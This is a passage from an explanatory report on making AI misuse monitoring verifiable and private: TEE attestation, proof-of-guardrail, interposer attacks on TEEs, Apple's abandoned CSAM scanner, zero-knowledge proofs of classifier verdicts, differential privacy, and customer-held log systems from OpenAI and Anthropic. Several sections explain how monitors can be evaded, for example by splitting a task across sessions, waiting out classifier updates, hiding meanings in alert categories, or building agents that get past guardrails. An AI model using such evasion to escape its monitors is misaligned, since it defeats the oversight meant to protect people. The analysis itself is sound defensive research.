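| Meta Private Processing | A log held by another company; two outside audits | A build process that outsiders can fully repeat |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | The design | A running system |
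| OpenPcc | Source code and build instructions | The internal designs of Intel's and Nvidia's chips |

Among the systems that serve the public, Apple's gives researchers the most to inspect. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let a researcher run the server software on a Mac. It also explains that the servers have no remote shell for staff to log in through and no general-purpose logging, so only approved kinds of record can leave. But Apple can take up to 90 days after logging a version to publish its image. During that time, iPhones can send data to software that no outsider has examined, though Apple can't later deny having listed it. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, shows that Apple's revised security guide also covers settings that can change while a server is running, so researchers have to work out what those settings can do as well as what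 the image contains.

In July 2026, a researcher at a security company used Apple's tools to find a serious flaw. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the flaw was in the program that prepares a server at start-up and could redirect the server's telemetry to an outside address. (This Sentry is not the error-reporting firm that Claude Code uses.) Apple paid a $150,000 reward. The flaw was in Apple's own software, so a server that contained it would presumably have passed attestation. But an outsider could find it because Apple had released the software.

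*OpenPcc* objects that Apple both runs the service and makes the chips that provide its attestation. Apple has since changed this for some requests, which its June 2026 announcement, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, said would run in Google's data centres on Intel and Nvidia chips. There, attestation of components that could leak user data if compromised requires signatures from at least two independent vendors, so a forger would have to defeat both. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Apple and Google wrote open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders could examine it. Apple still decides which software its devices will accept.

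Google's own system requires more trust from users. The phone encrypts its data for a public key built into its software, rather than looking up the server's measurement in a public log. An internal Google service called Borg Prime controls which servers may use the matching private key. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) summarises an audit on which ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 working days. The consultants found strong protection against a rogue administrator, but they also found that user data could be exposed if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so", for example by having Borg Prime authorise a modified server that sends copies of the data elsewhere.

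That exception covers the kind of secondary use that most concerns customers, because a strategy team that reads safety logs with the executives' approval isn't a rogue insider. Anderson and colleagues consider the exception unavoidable, since Google designs the chips that process the data and could always build in a leak. Google could still make such a change easier to detect, and in *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) it promises that future releases will let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

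Meta wanted to offer AI features in WhatsApp without reading people's messages. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) requires any attempt to weaken the protection to either stop the system or become publicly discoverable. The early version did not meet this requirement. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a 12-week security review, found 28 issues, eight of them severe. The system did not guarantee that signed reports were fresh, and an attacker could take over the protected machine through its start-up settings. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* reports that Meta fixed most of the issues before launch.

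Trail of Bits also found that outsiders couldn't rebuild Meta's images from source. It rated this severe because a tiny change to one program could create a backdoor that reviewers had little chance of finding. Meta has since made partial progress on this. *The Day the Provider*, a legal commentary on Meta's newer private chat, treats the two outside audits as some reason to believe the company's claims. That seems fair, though the audits examined only particular versions.

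Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design could protect different parties depending on how a company built it. In one version, the customer's software encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can read it. In another, the cloud company decrypts the prompt before passing it to the TEE, so the model stays secret but the customer's data does not. A provider that advertised "confidential inference" could be using either version, so customers would need to ask where their prompts are decrypted.

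OpenPcc offers some evidence on cost. Its researchers ran a small language model, Llama-3 8B, on an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100. Compared with a similar service without the protections, the wait for the first word rose by a median of 6.7%, and by 28.9% in the worst case, which involved a very short prompt. Obtaining a signed report took about two seconds, but many requests can share one. With $N$ requests per report, the cost of attestation in milliseconds per request is

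$$\frac{2{,}032}{N} + 1.53,$$

or about 22 milliseconds for 100 requests. These are encouraging numbers, but the largest models run across many chips at once, which the experiment didn't test. The prototype's client also accepts processors with out-of-date security firmware, which a careful customer would refuse.

### Putting the monitor beside the model

The model and the monitor both have to run in protected hardware, with encrypted connections between them. If the monitor is attested but the model runs on an ordinary server, the provider could scan the model's copy of the session.

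Google and Meta already use software to check what their AI systems write. Anderson and colleagues describe "AI Safety Modules" that run in TEEs and check each response against Google's policies before the user receives it. Meta uses a model called Output Guard. These filters show that software can check content without letting employees read it. Google's modules also look for copyrighted material, which has more to do with protecting Google from lawsuits than with preventing harm. An attestation would identify the filter but wouldn't distinguish its safety checks from those that protect the company.

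Cross-session detection is harder to fit into a system like Apple's, which is designed to stop anyone from singling out a user. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, single-use credentials show that a request is legitimate without revealing who sent it, and Apple's servers delete each request after answering it. These measures prevent an operator from picking out a particular journalist's requests and sending them to a compromised server, but they also prevent a monitor from detecting that 500 slightly different attempts at the same forbidden request came from one account.

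A provider could let the TEE keep encrypted summaries for each account for 30 days, under a key that only the logged classifier can use. Updating the classifier would then create a problem. If version 2 could read what version 1 had stored, a customer who trusted version 1 would have given a month of history to a program that didn't exist yet. If it couldn't, the monitor would lose its stored history with every update, and an attacker could wait for one. The provider could program version 1 to release its summaries only to a successor that an auditor had signed, but customers would then again have to trust the auditor. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing avoids some of these problems by leaving the logs with the customer.

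### Proving that a safety check took place

When a company builds an agent on another company's model, users can't see whether an advertised safety check ever runs. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) address this problem with attestation in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They use an open-source guardrail, a program that checks an agent's actions or answers. The developer places it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), inside a wrapper program that controls the agent's inputs and outputs. The hardware measures the wrapper and the guardrail, and the developer then loads the agent as secret data. For each answer, the TEE signs the measurement and a hash of the question and answer. A user can check the signature without learning how the agent works.

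Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud. They simulated a developer altering a line of the guardrail, and the user's check caught the change in all ten attempts. It also caught all 100 altered signatures and all 100 altered answers. Running in the TEE made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower. Signing added about a tenth of a second, and checking the signature took five milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, about 18.5 times as much as the small one that would otherwise have been enough ($0.0104), mainly because the TEE has to hold the whole program in memory.

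The paper warns repeatedly that this kind of proof does not establish safety. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails tested, caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. A malicious developer can study the open-source guardrail and design an agent that gets past it. A flaw in the wrapper might also let the agent run commands that bypass the check.

In the experiment, the agent's model and Llama Guard both ran on outside services, which the wrapper called over the internet. The signature therefore covered the code that requested Llama Guard's verdict but not the service that produced it, so the user had to trust that service. The paper also assumes that the developer can read the conversation.

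Proof-of-guardrail shows that a check took place, but people worried about surveillance also need to know that nothing else read the session. The proof would be equally valid if the developer had sold a copy of the session. To rule out such secondary use, the attested code would have to control every path the data could take, as Apple and OpenPcc try to ensure.

*Attestable Audits*, a 2025 paper by Schnabl and colleagues, describes a way to run an auditor's tests on a model inside a TEE without either the auditor or the model's owner having to reveal secrets to the other. A user can later check that the model answering them is the one that passed. Jin and colleagues point out that a developer using their system can change an agent without repeating a full audit. For a safety monitor, though, repeating the audit after each change might be an advantage. An auditor could run a classifier on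 thousands of sample sessions, including journalists' notes and plans for rival products, and publish how often it flagged each kind. The result would apply only to that classifier's measurement, and customers' software could refuse any other.

### Attacks on the memory of a running server

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on TEEs, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that the attacker fits between a server's processor and its memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000. Together, the attacks affected TEEs from Intel and AMD. TEE.fail also undermined Nvidia's protection for AI chips, which depends on the server's processor.

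To save time, these processors encrypt the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text every time, and the attacks exploit this. Someone who watches the connection to memory can notice repeats and gradually work out secrets from them, and someone who can redirect the traffic can feed old data back to the processor. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys used for attestation. Anyone with such a key can sign a report for code that isn't running in a TEE. In the earlier example, the developer's laptop would receive a validly signed 275 from a machine running something else.

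The chip makers replied that they did not design their products to resist attacks by people with physical access to the hardware. That is reasonable for a customer worried about hackers, who can't easily enter a guarded data centre, but much less reassuring for one worried about the company that runs it. A provider that rents its servers would need help from the cloud company's staff to carry out such an attack, so renting from an independent cloud offers some protection unless the two companies cooperate.

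Designers can limit the damage. Meta has fixed a missing freshness guarantee that could have let an attacker extract a key from one machine and keep using it with an old report. Apple photographs the components of its own servers in detail before sealing them, and it records the machines it uses at Google in a ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) contains an opinion from the accounting firm Ernst & Young on Apple's controls over server setup.

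Random routing helps as well. Suppose attackers control 20 of 10,000 servers and the system assigns requests at random. Any one request has a 0.2% chance of reaching a compromised server, and a person who makes 100 requests has about an 18% chance of losing at least one:

$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{100} \approx 18\%.$$

With random routing, attackers who compromised some of the servers would get a random sample of users and couldn't target a particular journalist. Random routing gives no protection if the operator has compromised every server.

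### What a matching hash leaves open

Even with perfect hardware, attestation only identifies the code that is running. If the provider openly logs version 2 of the classifier, which has the competitor's name on its target list, every check succeeds and the laptop confirms that it is connected to version 2. The classifier still scores the developer's plans.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* claims that code integrity lets the company enforce "purpose limitation guarantees". This is partly right, since a program that can't send out text can't supply a market-research team with customers' documents. But even a small result that the program outputs can be useful for another purpose.

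A fixed output format limits how much information a monitor can send out, but its outputs can still carry hidden meanings. If the monitor can report one of eight categories and one of four severities, there are 32 possible results, or five bits per session. A thousand sessions could carry 625 bytes, far too little to leak a company's source code, but one session is enough to mark a customer. The monitor's author could make "spam, lowest severity" mean "building a rival product", and the safety team's records would look ordinary to anyone who didn't know the hidden meaning. The size of encrypted traffic can also reveal a little, and Trail of Bits noted that Meta's system didn't disguise the length of the model's answers.

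Once the alert reaches an ordinary database, the TEE has no control over it, and customers again depend on the provider's access records and auditors.

### How published code and auditors narrow the gap

Defenders of attestation can reply that it is meant to be combined with published source code and reproducible builds. If the provider publishes the classifier's source, anyone can check it for a competitor's name or a strange use of the spam category. If the build is reproducible, they can also compile that source into an identical image, and so confirm that the code they read is the code whose hash the hardware signed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend this, and suggest using software that compares a finished program with its source when an exact rebuild isn't possible.

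deeglaze, in *Transparency has value*, argues that a provider can get much of the benefit without perfect reproducibility by publishing the source along with the exact set of tools that built it. Outsiders would then need good evidence that those tools, run on that source, produced the image. This is a useful halfway step for large systems, where small differences such as timestamps can spoil an exact match.

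A provider that can't publish everything can still let others review it. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) describes three levels of openness, depending on whether the reviewers are the company's own staff, an outside firm or the wider community. A safety monitor probably needs a mixture. The community could review the data-handling program and its output format, while an auditor reviews the secret malware patterns. The log would record which auditor approved each version.

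This reply is stronger for ordinary code than for classifiers that are neural networks. Nobody can find a competitor's name by reading a network's billions of published weights. Auditors have to test the network instead, and they could miss a response that only an unusual phrase triggers. A provider could make their job easier by using a small, readable program to decide what leaves the TEE and by limiting the number of alerts per thousand sessions.

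People who read the source code would also still have to trust the chip makers. Cryptographic proofs that need no trusted hardware would remove that dependence, but Anderson and colleagues judge the available methods far too slow to run a whole modern AI model.

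## What cryptographic proofs can guarantee about a scanner

In August 2021, Apple announced a scanner that would find known images of child sexual abuse among customers' photos being uploaded to iCloud, its storage service. The scanner would reveal nothing about anyone's other photos, a limit that would rest partly on cryptography. Apple never launched it, but the plan and the dispute over it led to detailed work on how outsiders can check a scanner whose target list has to stay secret, a problem AI companies share.

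### Matching photos against a list nobody may see

Apple could not publish the list, or even look at the images behind it, because possessing them is a crime, so child-safety organisations would supply fingerprints, or hashes, of the images instead. An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so Apple used a perceptual hash called NeuralHash, which gives the same number for a picture and for a cropped, resized or black-and-white copy.

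Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes two cryptographic steps. The first is private set intersection, a way to find the items two collections share without revealing the rest of either. Apple would scramble a list of fingerprints of known child abuse images and put it on every phone. For each photo the owner uploaded, the phone would compute a fingerprint, compare it with the scrambled list and attach an encrypted "safety voucher" containing the result and a small copy of the photo. The phone couldn't tell whether the photo had matched.

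The second step, threshold secret sharing, would stop Apple from opening any voucher until an account had enough matches. A version with a threshold of two shows how this works. Hide the secret number 7 in the line

$$y = 7 + 5x$$

and let each matching photo reveal one point on it, such as (1, 12) or (2, 17). Lines with every possible starting value pass through a single point, so one match reveals nothing. Two points fix the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. For a higher threshold, the line becomes a curve that needs more points to fix it.

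Apple planned to start with a threshold of 30 matches. Below that, its servers couldn't count the matches, because phones would mix in dummy vouchers. Above it, the servers could open only the matching vouchers. An employee would then look at the small copies of the images inside and report confirmed abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

The threshold was there to prevent false alarms. Apple (2021) compared 100 million ordinary photos with the list and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million and required the chance of wrongly flagging an account to stay below one in a trillion. If errors are independent, a library of $n$ photos produces $\lambda = n/1{,}000{,}000$ false matches on average, and the chance of at least 30 is

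$$P = \sum_{k=30}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{k}}{k!}.$$

That chance reaches one in a trillion only when the library holds about 5.8 million photos. But the calculation covers only accidental matches. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that within 48 hours of the publication of NeuralHash's code, anonymous programmers had made pictures with the same fingerprint as a chosen image. Someone could send 30 such pictures to an enemy, and a second, secret hash on Apple's servers and the human reviewers would then have to catch the false matches.

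### The objection that the list could change unseen

Abelson and colleagues, a group of 14 security researchers, argued that someone could turn the scanner against dissidents just by adding a photo of a protest leader to the list. Users would not see the change, because the list was scrambled and the images behind it were secret.

Apple had anticipated much of this. It would discard any fingerprint that didn't come from at least two organisations under different governments. Every phone in the world would carry the same list as part of the operating system. Apple would publish the list's root hash, a single fingerprint of the whole list, and users could compare it with the one on their own phone. An auditor could visit Apple and confirm, without seeing any images, that the list contained only fingerprints the organisations had submitted in common.

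These safeguards would work well against a special list sent to one journalist, because that journalist's phone would show a different root hash. They are weaker against a bad entry that everyone receives. Abelson and colleagues ask what would happen if Russia and Belarus submitted a list together. They also point out that Apple could drop the two-government rule under pressure, and that it had already removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

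One of their attacks gets past an honest auditor. The attacker alters a real abuse image until it has the same fingerprint as a political photo, then gets it to both organisations. Both rightly add it to their collections, the auditor finds nothing wrong, and the scanner now matches the political photo. Apple's reviewers would see that photo and could dismiss the match, so the attack also needs their cooperation or a government order.

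Much of the group's case was that scanning on the phone invades a private space. This applies less to AI companies, which receive the customer's text on their servers anyway. The point about secrecy applies fully, because, according to the researchers, the public can also see little of how companies build the lists for existing server scanners.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021. *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection* notes that Apple later scrapped it. The old technical summary's web address now leads to Apple's *Expanded Protections*, which describes a feature that checks children's messages for nudity and sends no information off the device. Such a scanner needs much less verification because it doesn't report to anyone.

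### How outsiders can check a hidden list

*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022), by two British intelligence officials, proposes tying every search to the published list. The company builds a Merkle tree from the fingerprints by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one root hash remains. Any change to the list changes the root. If the scanner's list doesn't match the published root, the search fails. For a list of 1,048,576 ($2^{20}$) entries, the company needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual hash size, to prove that one entry belongs to the tree.

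A root hash shows that everyone has the same list but not that the list is any good. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents three protocols that prove more than this.

The first lets outside groups certify the list. A child-safety charity and a civil-liberties organisation could each examine the entries and sign the list, and users could check the signatures without seeing what the groups saw. The public code, catalogued by ecosyste.ms, uses a type of signature that lets software combine many groups' approvals into a single short signature.

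The second proves that a particular lawful item is not on the list. A toy example shows how this is possible when the list is scrambled. Suppose the company scrambles each fingerprint by raising it to a secret power and keeping the remainder after division by 23. If the secret power is 3, the fingerprints 4, 9 and 13 become 18, 16 and 12, and the company publishes those. A protest group asks about its leaflet, which has the fingerprint 6. The company calculates

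$$6^3 = 216 = 9 \times 23 + 9,$$

answers "9", and adds a zero-knowledge proof that it used the same secret power as the scanner. Anyone can see that 9 is not among 18, 16 and 12, so the leaflet isn't on the list. With numbers this small, an outsider could find the secret power by trying a few, but real systems use numbers far too large for that.

The third protocol eventually notifies users of false matches. Under Apple's plan, a person whose holiday photos had reached a reviewer by mistake would never have known. The protocol presumably delays the notice because an immediate one would help abusers test the scanner. The notice offers less protection against a corrupt list, since a political photo that somebody deliberately added to the list produces a true match.

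Scheffler and colleagues describe the protocols as practical, efficient and compatible with existing designs. Human review will probably be a greater burden than running the protocols, because somebody has to examine every new entry before signing it, and the scanner misses that material in the meantime. The researchers also accept that technology alone can't settle whether a list or its operator deserves trust.

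### From known images to new text

AI companies could use these methods for part of their scanning today. About 84% of Anthropic's child-safety reports in early 2026 came from matches with known images. Scanning for fingerprints of known malware would work the same way.

But most misuse of agents takes the form of new text, which lists handle badly. Abelson and colleagues mention a Europol list of about 5,000 words for drugs and guns, which would flag hunters, gun collectors and novelists. Companies therefore use trained classifiers, which have no entries for a charity to examine.

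A company could still prove that the classifier gives a particular leaflet a low score, but the proof would not cover the same leaflet with a few words changed. Even 200 low scores would be little evidence of how the classifier would score another text. If the scanner used a list instead, one proof that a leaflet's fingerprint is not on it would cover every copy with the same fingerprint.

Certification carries over better when the classifier is a general model with written instructions, like those Anthropic uses. Outside groups could read and sign the instructions as they would a list, though they would find it harder to vouch for how the model interprets them. Notification carries over most easily because it depends only on what happened to the user's session, not on how the scanner reached its result.

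### Proving that a particular model gave the verdict

Even a classifier that nobody can read can be pinned down. The company publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For each session it can then supply a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced the verdict. Write $W$ for the weights, $r$ for a random number that prevents guessing, $C$ for the commitment, $x$ for the session and $y$ for the verdict. The company proves that it knows $W$ and $r$ such that

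$$C = H(W \,\|\, r) \quad \text{and} \quad y = f_W(x),$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $f_W$ is the model with those weights. The checker learns nothing else about $W$. If the session is also secret, the company can commit to it as well.

Checking can be much faster than running the model, because a random test exposes a wrong calculation. Suppose a company claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

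The checker picks random numbers, say 1 and 2, and multiplies both sides by them. The left side gives 63 and 143 and the right side gives 63 and 145, so the claim is false (the 51 should be 50). For large tables of numbers, like those in a neural network, this takes much less work than redoing the multiplication. Zero-knowledge proofs apply related tests to numbers that stay hidden.

Producing the proof is the slow part. Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM (2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Qu and colleagues' zkGPT (2025) took less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. At those speeds, proving a million verdicts a day would take about 10,400 machines for the larger model and about 290 for the smaller one. Long agent sessions would need more machines, but newer systems are probably faster.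 Ansari's estimate that such proofs are five to ten years from practical use seems reasonable for the largest models but too long for a small classifier.

Spot checks would reduce the number of proofs needed. The company would commit to all one million verdicts, and an auditor would then choose 1,000 at random for the company to prove. If the company had secretly used another classifier on 5,000 sessions, the auditor would have about a 99% chance of finding out. If it had done so only for the 50 journalists in the earlier example, the chance would be about 5%.

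Rerunning the model is another option. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that hashes all the data entering and leaving an AI company's cluster of computers. Inspectors can later choose a hash, rerun the corresponding inputs in a separate facility and see whether the outputs match. Hashing every network packet takes a lot of storage, but hashing less often makes each check longer, and checking a monthly hash would mean rerunning a month of traffic. Since the device covers everything that crosses the connection, if an unlisted scorer sent out its results, the company would have to explain the resulting hash. But the facility needs the readable inputs, so customers would have to trust whoever ran it.

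### When the verdict depends on a person

Some verdicts depend on human judgment as well as calculation. For example, a classifier flags a request for a network scanner, and a reviewer decides whether it came from an intruder or from the network's administrator. If the reviewer judges the session an attack, the company might want to prove that to a regulator without handing over the session.

In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) ask whether proofs of this kind are always possible. They treat the outside judgement as an oracle, a source that a computation can query but not inspect. In one of their examples, an employer needs to know that a worker is fit to work at heights, but that conclusion depends on a physician's judgement of records the employer shouldn't see.

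Their first theorem is that no general method exists. For some computations with an oracle, any proof that reliably convinces the checker also lets the checker recover the secret, even if the checker may spend much longer than the original computation took. The argument uses an enormous table filled with random zeros and ones. It has one row for every possible secret of $m$ bits and $m$ columns, and only the oracle can read it. The prover claims to know a row that is all zeros. The chance that no such row exists is

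$$\left(1 - 2^{-m}\right)^{2^m} \approx 37\%.$$

In that case, a cheating prover can pick any row, pretend that it contains only zeros, and otherwise act exactly as an honest prover would. The checker sees the same messages from both. It could tell them apart only by asking the oracle about that row, but it doesn't know which row to ask about because the row is the secret.

Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, doesn't help. If both systems know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only one knows it, the opponent and the judge together are in the same position as the checker in the first theorem.

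The result applies to oracles in general, so particular checks may still be possible. It does not apply to ordinary classifiers, because their verdicts are calculations. Chiesa and colleagues then prove that the obstacle can be avoided if the oracle signs each question together with its answer. The prover can show in zero knowledge that it holds correctly signed answers that support the claim, without the checker having to query the oracle. The proof needs only standard hash functions and is quick to check.

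This arrangement requires trusting the signer, who sees the questions and could sign a false answer. For a flagged session, the signer is a reviewer who has read the session. A signature provides little assurance if it comes from an employee who would lose their job for refusing, so the arrangement makes most sense if the reviewer works for someone else.

### Publishing totals without exposing individuals

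Companies also study monitoring data to learn how people use their products, and they may say they look only at totals, which can still expose people. If a company reports that 40 users asked about organising a protest, and then reports 39 after one person closes an account, the difference reveals what that person asked about.

Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise. Let $D$ be the data, $D'$ the same data without one person, and $M$ the process that produces the published figure. For any set of possible results $S$, the process must satisfy

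$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S],$$

and the same must hold with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. The smaller the number $\varepsilon$, the less any one person can affect what the public sees.

With $\varepsilon = 1$, a standard kind of noise keeps the published count within 3 of the true 40 about 95% of the time. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a particular user was among the 40 could become at most 73% sure after seeing the count. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that limit falls to 52.5%, but the count can be off by 30, which makes it useless.

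The protection weakens with repetition, since 52 weekly reports at $\varepsilon = 1$ together guarantee only $\varepsilon = 52$. It also covers individuals, not organisations. If a rival firm has 1,000 engineers, the noise that hides each engineer won't hide the firm. Tables that fully meet the privacy guarantee could still show a strategy team that the firm's work on a certain product had tripled.

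Anthropic's topic-grouping tool, Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, has no formal guarantee of this kind. Claude summarises each conversation, with instructions to omit private details. Software groups similar summaries, Claude writes a description of each group, and the system removes groups that come from too few accounts. A further check screens for private information that remains. Anthropic tested these layers and reported good results, but the protection depends on a model following its instructions.

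Google's provably private insights, announced in 2025, offers a formal guarantee that limits what its results reveal about any one person. Phones encrypt their data so that only published analysis code running in a TEE can open it. A language model in the TEE sorts each record into a category, and the system releases only counts with added noise. If the model misfiles someone's record, the count is slightly wrong, but the limit on what it reveals about that person still holds. The guarantee depends on the hardware working as its makers say.

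Clio has also helped Anthropic catch individual abusers. It revealed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. Anthropic removed the accounts, which required staff to trace a group of conversations back to them.

A differentially private system can't reliably detect an individual abuser. With $\varepsilon = 1$, an alarm that sounds 90% of the time when a particular abuser is present must also sound at least $90\% / e \approx 33\%$ of the time when that person is absent. Differential privacy can protect users' privacy in research on usage, but a monitor meant to find abusers needs some other limit on what it reveals.

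### What remains for institutions

| Claim | What a proof can establish | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Every customer faces the same target list | That the copies are identical | Customers or researchers who compare them |
| The list contains only abuse | Who approved it; that a named item is absent | Groups that examine the entries and can refuse |
| The stated classifier gave this verdict | That the committed weights produced it | A judgement on whether the classifier is acceptable |
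| A reviewer confirmed the abuse | That the reviewer signed the answer | An independent and honest reviewer |
| Published totals protect individuals | A limit on what they reveal about one person | A cap on $\varepsilon$ and on repeated reports |
| Nobody used the session for anything else | Nothing, if the company has a readable copy | Auditors, courts and employees who speak up |

The last row is the hardest because a proof covers only the calculation that somebody chose to prove. The maker of agent B, in the earlier example, could attach a valid proof to every malware verdict and still run its overnight search for competitors on a copy of the same sessions. Cryptography could prevent that only by denying the company a readable copy, but a company that runs the model on ordinary servers needs one to respond to requests.

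## Leaving the logs with the customer and sending back only an alert

A company that runs a model on ordinary servers has to read each prompt to answer it, but it doesn't have to keep a copy. In late summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a system that leaves the stored logs with the business customer. The provider still uses software to scan the logs for abuse spread over many sessions, but its staff don't need to read them.

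### Why businesses objected to the 30-day rule

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring businesses to give up zero data retention (ZDR) to use its most capable models, so that it could catch attacks spread over many requests. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft responded by restricting its internal use of the models. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on questions it keeps private, declined to run its verified tests of Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions.

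Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers and found that they generally accepted the security argument but had difficulty letting another company hold the data. A business that adds such a vendor has to notify its own customers, update contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Many firms also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, which their own staff are cleared to read but Anthropic's reviewers are not.

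Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, which includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, helped set the requirements. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that they spent months working out who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could see, and when a person could look. According to the article, Anthropic consulted a self-selected group of large buyers. Anthropic's own account mentions security, product, compliance and delivery teams, but nobody who represented the employees whose sessions the system would store.

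Competition probably led Anthropic to announce its alternative sooner. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that its rule would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. A week later OpenAI announced that it would keep offering ZDR for its best models. Anthropic announced its alternative 13 days after that.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

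OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on August 19. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective, summarises OpenAI's implementation instructions for customers.

Suppose a bank's developer asks an agent to repair a login system. The request goes to OpenAI's servers, where the model answers it and a classifier checks it. If the classifier flags the exchange for further review, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and the response and writes them to the bank's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The bank must keep the record there for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy. If the bank has turned on customer-managed keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the record.

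Automated systems then look for patterns across related exchanges. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation. In another, the person asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. If the systems find such a pattern, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity and can decide whether to act against the account. The bank receives the full alert and investigates it using its own records. It can send OpenAI the relevant content to appeal.

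Storing only some of the exchanges protects privacy, but it could also weaken detection. Suppose the classifier and the sampling rule together select 3% of innocent-looking requests, and an attacker splits a task into five of them. The chance that the system stores at least two, so that it has something to compare, is

$$1 - 0.97^5 - 5 \times 0.03 \times 0.97^4 \approx 0.8\%.$$

The real system may do much better than the example suggests, since its classifier may be good at picking out the pieces and the index may hold useful information about the rest. But the example shows why a provider that promises to store little will be tempted to widen the sample.

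OpenAI's August announcement described a second arrangement, in which OpenAI stores the content encrypted under keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. The current documentation is slightly different. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on servers it manages and excludes them from human review "unless required by applicable law". OpenAI would have little need for that exception if its staff had no way to get the keys, although it could be there for cases in which the customer cooperates. On that page, OpenAI doesn't say who holds the keys to these logs. The section on customer-managed keys mentions only the data that a feature needs to work, which OpenAI treats as separate from abuse-monitoring logs.

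OpenAI can move a customer from ZDR to Private Retention for particular models by giving advance written notice, without having to show a severe risk. It does have to show one before using the stricter arrangement that lets its staff read flagged content.

According to Convective, the phased rollout began on September 22. OpenAI's documentation now lists Private Safety Processing among its ZDR options. OpenAI also promised a technical white paper for September. The documentation refers customers to Appendix A of that paper for more on Private Retention.

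### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced on September 1, lets customers keep the activity data used for monitoring in their own Amazon, Microsoft or Google storage, under their own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's automated systems analyse "a rolling window of traffic" for serious misuse. Its examples are users trying to build the means for cyber or biological attacks, and traffic suggesting that an unauthorised person has a customer's login details or access keys. The system sends its flags directly to the customer, whose staff review them.

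Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are three separate options. A business that turned on only the first would keep its logs in its own account, but Anthropic's employees might still be able to review them. Outsiders therefore learn little from a business's promise that "we use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards" unless it also says which options it chose.

Anthropic hasn't disclosed how long the rolling window is, as Help Net Security points out, so outsiders can't work out how slowly an attacker would have to act to avoid detection. Sources also differ on how long the data is stored. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* predicted that the 30-day requirement would still apply on the customer's servers, while The Stack reported that customers could store the data under their own retention policies.

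The system entered public beta for eligible customers on November 23, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Expands Availability of AI Safety Monitoring With Zero Data Retention* (2026). In the meantime, Anthropic has let some businesses use the models with ordinary zero data retention for their own internal applications. It may change or withdraw this arrangement.

| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
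|---|---|---|
| Stored content | Documented: customer's storage, or OpenAI's servers under Private Retention | Announced: customer's storage, if chosen |
| Keys | Documented: customer's keys optional; unclear for Private Retention | Announced: customer's keys optional |
| What the monitor reads | Documented: flagged exchanges and a sample | Announced: a rolling window; length undisclosed |
| How it reads encrypted records | Undisclosed in early September; white paper since cited | Undisclosed in early September |
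| What the provider receives | Announced: category and severity | Not stated in the announcement |
| Who reviews a flag | Announced: the customer | Announced: the customer, if chosen |
| Appeals | Announced: customer may share content | Not described in the announcement |

### How much an alert can reveal

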